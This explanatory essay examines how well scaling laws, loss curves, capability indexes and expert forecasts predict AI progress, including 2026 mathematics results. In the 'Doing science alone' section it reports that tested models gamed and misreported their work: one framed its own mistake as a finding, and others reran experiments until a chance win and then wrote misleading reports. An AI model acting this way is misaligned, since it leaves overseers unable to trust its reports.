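Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and just over 16 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and fitted the results with

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. The first term is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The second shrinks as the model grows and the third as it gets more text.

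DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or 1.993. Most of the avoidable loss comes from the third term, so Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. With only slightly more computation, DeepMind could therefore train a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or 1.937. Hoffmann and colleagues trained this model, Chinchilla, and it did better than Gopher on nearly every task. On a broad test of school and professional subjects, it scored 67.5 per cent, against 60 for Gopher.

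Chinchilla was more than four times as large as any model used to fit the formula, so this was a real prediction. Predictions at much larger scales are less certain. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data they recovered from one of DeepMind's charts and estimated the unavoidable loss at 1.82 instead of 1.69. The two versions' predictions differ by about 0.04 for Chinchilla and by almost 0.10 for a model with 100 times as many parameters and 100 times as much text.

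OpenAI made a more ambitious forecast for GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it fitted a curve to the results of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code, and the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of short programming problems. The forecasts were good for five of the six difficulty groups, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

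The report also describes a failure of extrapolation. In one test, a model reads about a bet and has to judge whether it was sensible, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on this test because the outcome influenced their answers, but GPT-4 got almost every question right.

### Sutskever's ages of research and scaling

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a year or so, and that the field was now going back to research with much bigger computers. During the age of scaling, companies had a reliable recipe for turning more data and computation into better models. This made it easier to raise money, because scaling was a low-risk investment, whereas money spent on research may produce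 nothing.

The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) gives his reasons for thinking that this period is over. He argues that the supply of text is finite, that more resources no longer guarantee a large improvement, and that models generalise much worse than people. After some readers concluded that he expected progress to stall, he clarified on X that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing.

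Sutskever's criterion is close to the definition of the engineering stage, but he applies it to the goal of building a better model. An investor who wants a product that customers will pay more for next year can reasonably rely on the recipe. The same investment may be a poor bet on AGI, because a better model may still lack whatever AGI needs. His clarification allows for this, but it also makes his view hard to test, since neither rapid nor slow progress would refute it. He also has a stake in the question, because his company has raised $3 billion to do research instead of selling products.

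The dates fit less well than the criterion. OpenAI's first reasoning model came out in 2024, in the middle of the age of scaling, and it depended on a new way of training. In 2026, after Sutskever had declared the age of scaling over, pretraining suddenly improved.

### The loss figures of 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which AI developers usually keep secret. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that training a better predictor of text is the main source of progress in AI, and that other techniques mostly harness the intelligence this training produces. His measure is log-perplexity. OpenAI calculates it by taking the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaging over text the model has not seen, and reversing the sign.

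GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, reached 0.761. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability that the model assigns to the right token rose from 40 per cent for GPT-4 to 47 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Almost all of the improvement in pretraining loss since GPT-4 came in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the released models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

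Scaling laws give no reason to expect this speedup. In Hoffmann's formula, giving Chinchilla ten times the computation, divided equally between model size and training text, reduces its loss by 0.072. A second tenfold increase reduces it by only 0.051. If a company keeps multiplying its computation at a steady rate, its loss should therefore fall more and more slowly. For the loss to start falling seven times as fast, OpenAI must have either greatly increased its computation in a short time or found better methods.

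It may have done both. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI is widely thought to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model the company finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and then used computers it had been unable to use before. Its models' loss would fall quickly while the company caught up and more slowly afterwards.

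Anthropic's figures support this explanation. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki by publishing the company's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. 机器之心's Chinese-language article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists them. Between March 2023 and April 2026, the loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 to 0.250, or about 0.020 a year. By November its best released model, Fable 5.2, had reached 0.237, a rate of about 0.022 a year since April. An unreleased model had reached 0.225, and counting that one roughly doubles the earlier rate. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text and in different units, so their losses aren't directly comparable. But each company's rate can be compared with its own past, and Anthropic's has increased far less than sevenfold.

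The measurements may also be flawed. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text. Such errors could distort the comparison with the earliest models, but they would have to be large to explain the whole fall within 2026.

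The forecast depends on which explanation is right. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI's released models continue to improve at the pace of 2026, they will reach that loss in the spring of 2027. At the earlier pace, they would take until 2029 or 2030. Pachocki thinks progress could speed up further, with many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. The formula can't show which pace to expect, because it describes what happens when a developer scales up one set of methods, and the disagreement is about how quickly those methods will change.

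### Equal loss, unequal capability

Even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would leave out the effects of what developers do next, which is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely. To compare the results, researchers need a measure of what the finished model can do.

The most widely used measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It has to deal with the problem that good models soon get nearly everything right on any single test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by estimating the capability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. In their method, a model of capability c should score about

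1/(1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

on a test of difficulty d, where a describes how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link their tests. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

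Anthropic keeps its own version of this index. Kaplan set its scores against OpenAI's losses, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the comparison:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but reinforcement learning raised the third model's score to 22 points above the first's. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores well below o3. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability, not an upper one. A forecaster can therefore use a model's loss to estimate the least it will be able to do, provided the developer finishes training it competently.

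Kaplan and Pachocki were also arguing about policy. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, while Kaplan thinks a cap on loss alone would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning. Each has reasons to prefer his own measure, but the figures in the table don't depend on that argument.

### A smooth trend and two breaks

The index has risen at a nearly constant rate since the first reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI puts the trend at 14 points a year since September 2024. A line with that slope, starting from o1-mini's score of 136.6 that month, comes within three points of the score of every record-setting model up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

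Nobody could have known the slope in September 2024. Models without reasoning had been improving by about 6 points a year, and extending that trend from the best of them would have given about 145 points for November 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a few days later. Claude's score was also about 7 points above the faster line, or half a year ahead of it.

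To judge whether the November scores mark another change of slope, a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page the blogger nostalgebraist keeps adding to, suggests looking at each company separately. In 2024 only OpenAI's rate of improvement rose, but its models were so far ahead that they set the trend for the whole field. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled in late 2025, and by 2026 Anthropic was in front. So each company may have sped up once, when it learned to use reinforcement learning on a large scale. If so, there is no reason to expect the field's rate of improvement to keep doubling.

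METR's measurements give similar figures for the size of the change but don't establish its cause. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI assistance with research had probably driven much of the gain, though it had no decisive evidence. If a new training method was responsible instead, the forecast would be different, because a company can adopt a new method only once, while AI assistance may keep getting better.

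The regular trend also depends partly on what people measure. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three. The exception was a set of unusual programming tasks in which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. If so, the faster progress of the past two years is partly progress on the kinds of task that developers chose to train for, and AGI would also have to handle the other kinds.

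OpenAI's loss also does not match the capability indexes, which have not shown the sevenfold acceleration of 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a model with a much lower loss may not improve equally on tests that allow long answers. METR needed a hypothesis because nobody has a formula that converts loss into capability across different generations of model.

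### A trend kept up by new ideas

Kaplan says that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capability in recent years. If he is right, money and computation don't explain a smooth trend as simply as they would if developers had been enlarging the same kind of model year after year. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had generally assumed more, so anybody who fitted a curve of capability against those estimates used the wrong inputs.

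Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments and for reinforcement learning. But computation used this way is an input to finding better methods, and nobody has a law that predicts how many improvements a given number of experiments will yield.

Estimates differ widely on how fast *efficiency* has improved, meaning how much less computation developers need to reach the same result. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates, which range from just under threefold to about fourfold a year, and Ho and colleagues put it at about sixfold. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, got a lower figure by training small models with different combinations of the training methods and text collections published in each year between 2019 and 2025. Better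 text made training 12 times as efficient over the period and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined factor of about 44, or 1.9 a year.

Their models used about a ten-millionth of 10²⁶ operations, and they could test only published techniques. They also think their method undervalues improved model designs, which helped mainly by stopping very large training runs from breaking down. The true rate for the leading companies is probably higher, but the uncertainty matters because small yearly differences compound. Over five years, an annual factor of 1.9 multiplies efficiency by 25, while a factor of 6 multiplies it by almost 8,000.

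The earlier model of missing ideas offers one explanation of how a trend can depend on ideas and still be smooth. If researchers expect to find n ideas in a given period, the actual number will typically differ from n by about √n. If they average one important idea every two years, they expect 2.5 in five years, give or take 1.6, so their progress is very uncertain. If they average fifty small improvements a year, they expect 250 in five years, give or take 16, which is an uncertainty of only about 6 per cent. They can make this prediction without knowing what the improvements will be. Patel and Han's results fit this model, because the gains from text and from methods were mostly independent, so a failure in one would not have cancelled the other.

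The computer industry relied on such a supply of ideas for half a century. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Engineers kept close to that rate for decades, but doing so repeatedly required new materials, new kinds of transistor, and new ways of printing circuits that Moore could not have described. Processor speed, which had risen along with the number of components, almost stopped rising in the mid-2000s because smaller transistors no longer used proportionately less power, so faster chips became too hot. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor from a line it had once expected to reach about 10 gigahertz.

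A field that depends on future ideas to reach its goal is still in its research stage, even when a smooth trend seems to lead there. Research with such a trend is still easier to forecast than the search for a room-temperature superconductor. If the goal needs only more small improvements like the past ones, a forecaster can reasonably extend the trend for a few years. But the trend can't show that the goal needs nothing else. Reasoning models, for example, weren't a small improvement, and extending the trend would not have predicted them.

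### Predicting particular abilities

A model that is 14 points better may satisfy an investor, but AGI is defined by what it can do. Nobody knows what loss or index score AGI corresponds to, or whether there is one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, responded to OpenAI's figures that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This slightly overstates the case, because OpenAI did forecast GPT-4's score on programming problems. But it could do so only because smaller models already solved some of them, and it left out the 15 hardest, for which those models provided too little evidence.

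A steady improvement can produce a sudden ability. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a model must get all of them right, and its mistakes are independent. If it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it will complete the task about once in 200 attempts. At 99 per cent it will succeed 61 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent, 95 per cent of the time. Somebody who tested only the first model would probably have said that it couldn't do the task. Knowing the number of steps and the rate of improvement would have made the change predictable, but for a problem that no one has solved, the number of steps is unknown. A task may also contain one step that the model never gets right, in which case improving the other 49 doesn't help.

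The clearest surprise came in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution by one of its models to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier-Stokes equations for viscous fluids. The median forecast was almost three decades too late, an error as large as those of early forecasters of fusion and machine translation, who expected success too soon.

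### How forecasters did

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he checked how this and other forecasts had turned out, and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better, but they also expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks a reader would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

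In August 2025 he had joined a forecasting panel, so he could also score himself:

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
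| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

He had expected faster progress on both tests than most people did, but his forecasts were still too slow, and he gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend in capabilities would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't realised that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test represents about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent. He corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025, and his forecasts after that were more accurate.

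Todd's results support extrapolating trends over short periods. His first mistake was trusting the trend too little, and his second was misreading how scores rise along it. He correctly predicted that all the trends would continue and that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment. But he did badly where no trend existed. He gave AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights.

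Forecasts have also overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, described an extremely fast path to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), calculated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the pace they had described, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the scenario's last stage, from AI that can do all programming to superintelligence, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. These dates assume that the pace measured on test scores will continue through a stage nobody has yet reached, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the growth of computation and staff to slow before then.

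## Whether basic ideas are still missing

Test scores can keep improving for years without showing whether the methods behind them will be enough for AGI. People who build and study AI systems disagree about this, and several have said what they think is missing, with answers ranging from almost nothing to a different kind of learning. Some of these claims were specific enough to compare with what AI systems did in 2026, especially in mathematics.

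### The positions

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". In August, when OpenAI released GPT-5, he told reporters that something important was still missing. For example, the model didn't keep learning while people used it. Both statements can be true, since OpenAI could know how to build something it hadn't built yet. But Altman published no design or schedule for the missing part, so outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI knew how to build it. In September 2026 Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that Greg Brockman had said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that AGI was here.

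Adam Khoja and Laura Hiscott made a more detailed case for "mostly engineering" in "AGI's Last Bottlenecks" (October 2025). They used a definition that divides human intelligence into ten abilities, each worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. They judged that ordinary research and engineering would probably close nearly all the remaining gaps, but that storing new long-term memories, where both models scored zero, might require a breakthrough. The total can mislead, because a model with full marks for everything else would score 90 and might still be useless in a job that takes months to learn.

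Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, told an Axios conference in December 2025 that he suspected AGI would need one or two more big advances in addition to scaling. He said developers must still push scaling as far as it will go, because larger versions of today's systems would be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it. At Davos a month later, he said that coding and mathematics were easier to automate because a computer can check the answers, and that coming up with a good question or hypothesis was much harder. He has also asked whether an AI system could invent a game as good as Go, rather than a new move in it.

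Yann LeCun thinks the field should start from something other than language models. He says they lack a *world model*, the internal simulation that an animal uses to predict what its actions will do. In 2022 he proposed training systems to predict abstract descriptions of what happens next, instead of words or pixels, and in late 2025 he left Meta to start a company for this work. At least one of his claims was wrong. In January 2022 he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering questions of this kind.

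Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the brain as a guide to AI, also expects language models to fall short of superintelligence. He expects it to come from something closer to the learning algorithm of the human cortex. He points out that a language model trained on a remark becomes more likely to make the same remark in the same context, whereas a person who hears it may ask what the speaker means. He thinks the brain's algorithm has a fairly simple core. Once a system with that core does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to take at most about 30 person-years of further work.

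Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that developers would first have weak versions of the new method and would combine them with language models, so progress would be more gradual. Another reader added that evolution improves brains in small steps, each of which must have been useful on its own. That argument is weaker than it looks, because someone copying a steam engine part by part may find that nothing works until the last part is in place. If Byrnes is right, AGI work could still seem to be deep in its research stage until shortly before AGI arrives.

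Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks that general intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas that people don't have. In his 2025 debate with Demski, he said that language models don't get ideas *originarily*, meaning that they copy ideas instead of being the source of their own grasp of them. An idea gained originarily need not be new to the world. A small child works out what a chair is more or less alone, and then attaches the word "chair" to the result. He doubted that a model could pick up this ability from text, because people rarely write down how they think. With a few exceptions, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, mathematicians publish the finished argument and leave out the false starts.

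In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Sceptics often quote this figure, but the question was about enlarging existing systems. Khoja and Hiscott could have given the same answer, since they expect developers to improve the methods as well as enlarge the systems. The survey also predates the mathematical results of 2026.

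### Learning after deployment

A language model's weights normally stay fixed from one release to the next. The model can use whatever is in its context, including notes it wrote earlier, but a month of work for a customer leaves its weights unchanged. *Continual learning* would let it keep improving from experience, as an employee does.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that developers can't automate a whole job by building in a fixed set of skills. In every job, workers do a hundred things a day that take judgement and knowledge of the situation, and these differ between people and from one day to the next. He still expected AGI within a decade or two, with larger effects than people anticipated, because billions of copies could pool what each had learned.

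Developers can partly make up for the gap by training a new model on whatever the old one got wrong. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. Epoch AI has seen the benefit when testing models on its staff's work. It dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

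New releases help less when a task depends on knowledge specific to one workplace. Hong and colleagues also gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphics and asked for a new one. It drew a chart cluttered with far too much information, while an Epoch designer produced a simple one. In general, the models did worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples than on clearly defined tasks such as coding. A new designer might make the same mistake in the first week, but would probably stop after a few corrections.

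It is unclear whether better notes and longer contexts can close this gap. Byrnes believes that no change to the later stages of a language model's training could produce real continual learning. Hassabis treats it as a problem the field can solve, but nobody has publicly shown a solution that works as well as an employee's memory.

### Learning from little data

By adolescence, a child has heard perhaps 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much. Benson-Tilsen sees this inefficiency as a sign that the models lack something. He predicted that nobody would soon match the performance of current language models with 1/300 of the data.

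Demski gave two reasons to think that the gap is not fundamental. The first was that some entrants in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on about as much text as a child hears, reached the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen answered, "Ok… so it does much worse, you're saying?" Demski's second reason was that larger models generally need less text to reach a given performance, so the gap might shrink as models grow.

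According to Hoffmann's formula, which predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text, making a model larger can only partly make up for having less text. Chinchilla's avoidable loss was 0.247, of which 0.163 came from the limited amount of text. With 300 times less text, the 0.163 would grow by a factor of 300^0.28, or about 4.9, to roughly 0.81, so even an infinitely large model would do much worse than Chinchilla. To match Chinchilla, it would need about 320 billion tokens, only 4.4 times fewer than the 1.4 trillion Chinchilla was trained on.

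The formula describes models trained on a single pass through their text, with the methods of 2022. In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford studied how well a developer could do with unlimited computation but little text. They repeated the text, did more to keep the models from memorising it, and averaged the predictions of several models. They estimated that this could match a standard recipe while using only about a fifth as much text. The prediction has held up, since nobody has publicly come close to a factor of 300, though companies keep their training sets secret and one of them may have done better than Kim's group.

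The comparison with children depends on what counts as data. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. He concludes that text is too narrow a source and that AI systems should learn from video. But children who are blind from birth also learn to speak and reason, so visual data can't fully explain how children learn these skills.

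### Forming new concepts

Demski thought language models could already form concepts to a small degree. He cited an experiment in which a model trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write the program for it. Benson-Tilsen replied that the model had merely attached a label to ideas it already had. He predicted that language models would not soon invent mathematical concepts that mathematicians find interesting.

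In 2025 Demski's experience supported this prediction. He could have a long, accurate conversation with a model about category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, as long as he kept to textbook material. When he asked a model to prove a new theorem, the proof usually contained a basic error, such as assuming what it was supposed to prove. Newer models' errors were harder to spot. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the mathematician Daniel Litt put the models at about the level of a contest problem as late as January 2026.

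Four months later an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. He had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows more slowly than n^(1+ε) for every fixed ε above zero. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, explains that the model used results from algebraic number theory to construct sets of points that break this limit, with an ε of about 10⁻³⁸. The mathematician Will Sawin soon improved the construction to about n^1.014 pairs. The model combined existing ideas in a way that nobody had managed in eighty years.

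Other results followed quickly. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* that in July AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomials can undo a transformation made by other polynomials. By August OpenAI had solved a problem in quantum complexity theory that Henry Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. Yuen (2026) wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he felt the importance of the new batch of problems "in my bones".

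On 6 October OpenAI published solutions or progress on 372 open problems. It had tried about 4,000, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), a success rate of about 9 per cent. The model solved 63 per cent of the 372 completely, and special cases of another 27 per cent. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, and most of the rest were general proofs. Some 42 per cent had a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A proof that assumes its own conclusion can't pass such a check, so on these problems the model had overcome the weakness that Demski described.

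One of the October results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Take a large number of unknowns, each of which can have one of k colours, and a list of rules. Each rule links two unknowns, so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. A computer can easily find out whether all the rules can hold at once, by trying each colour for one unknown and following the rules from there. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard if a few rules may fail. With enough colours, for example, it should be NP-hard to distinguish a list in which 99 per cent of the rules can hold together from one in which at most 1 per cent can. (An efficient method for any NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of others that most computer scientists believe have no efficient solution.)

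Researchers usually prove results of this kind by encoding each colour as a long string of bits and designing a test that compares a few of the bits after adding random noise. The best-known encoding, the *long code*, uses 2^k bits for k colours. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for many years. In a message that Aaronson (2026) published in *The Mathocalypse*, she wrote that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She called the code a crazy recursive construction, different from both the long code and a shorter one.

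Moshkovitz was much less impressed with the writing. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, partly because it relied on earlier work without explaining why that work applied. She still thought there might be a proof that uses a more natural code. Human experts still had ideas too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result amid rumours of OpenAI's proof.

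Some of the other October results departed from what experts believed or had tried. Aaronson mentions a way to multiply two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, down from the earlier record of about n^2.37, and says it takes a completely different approach. Another result answers a question about quantum computers that he and Greg Kuperberg asked in 2007, and the answer is the opposite of what most experts expected. A system that only repeated the consensus of its training text would probably not have found either result.

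The code in the Unique Games proof refutes Benson-Tilsen's prediction about concepts if the prediction is read plainly, because the code is new, does a job that earlier codes had not done, and interested an expert on the problem. But Benson-Tilsen had set a stricter test. When asked whether earlier AI solutions to some of Erdős's problems had changed his mind, he said they had done so very little. He expects many gains wherever a system can work through existing formal material. He would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began reading many concepts directly out of the models' reasoning and using them in further theory, though he thought even this might be possible without much progress towards general intelligence.

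It is too early to say whether the 2026 results meet this higher standard. In one encouraging case, AI found an object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. Quanta Magazine reports that the mathematician Philip Engel expects his colleagues to generalise it into a "little bit of a zoo". In November, mathematicians were racing to simplify AI proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, and simpler proofs may make the concepts easier to reuse. But little of the model's reasoning is available to read. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI released the prompts and a summary of the attempts for only ten of the 372 results.

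All these problems also came from people, so answering them doesn't show that AI can think of a good question, which Hassabis distinguishes from answering one. People would still choose the direction in the future Moshkovitz imagined, which would be "heavenly" for mathematicians with vision and creative ideas because AI could help them check and carry out those ideas.

### Doing science alone

Benson-Tilsen's other prediction was that language models would not soon do insightful science on their own. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, which is some evidence against this prediction. But most scientists also have to decide what to study, run experiments, and notice what matters in the results.

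Epoch AI tested six models on its own work, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's capabilities index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November, Hong (2026) found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to improve a study without help.

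Hong and colleagues report that the two best models in the October round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Astra spoiled one study with a small mistake. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, it allowed them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

Epoch AI also tested whether models can come up with a new training method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to improve on a strong existing method. They compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Sol achieved about 15 per cent of the paper's gain, adjusted for its slower training, apparently by copying older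 methods. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and then wrote misleading reports.

Newer models that had probably memorised the paper also failed to match it, so models had trouble both finding an idea and carrying it out. This is only one problem, and a hard one, since Epoch chose a paper whose idea had succeeded and most researchers' ideas don't. The misleading reports fit what Demski suspected in 2025, that models made bad arguments partly because training had taught them to satisfy a request instead of admitting that they couldn't.

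Studies of other sciences suggest the same. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) describes an experiment with 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories. The agents produced rigorous research, but it was less novel than people's and they still needed human guidance. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Reasoning models explored a wider range of ideas than earlier models, but no model suggested without prompting that an effect might not exist, which people do more readily. The ratings are a poor measure of originality, because the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new.

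AI systems do best where a computer can check the answer. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 they would have even odds of completing some programming jobs that would take a person years or decades, but only jobs that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Mathematics is also easy to check, at least in Lean, and the October proofs suggest that AI systems can now do some mathematics that does need new ideas. For experimental science, Benson-Tilsen's prediction has held so far.

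### Generalisation

Somebody *generalises* well if they can apply what they have learned to new kinds of situations. Models can be far better than people at one task and fail at another that looks easier. The business professor Ethan Mollick therefore called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", according to Mowshowitz.

ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability with interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software that connects every company's model to the puzzles, and nearly 100 per cent with software adapted to that model. The model may have had the ability all along and been held back by the standard software, or the people who wrote the adapted software may have done some of the generalising. To settle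 this, somebody would have to try the adapted software, unchanged, on a new kind of puzzle.

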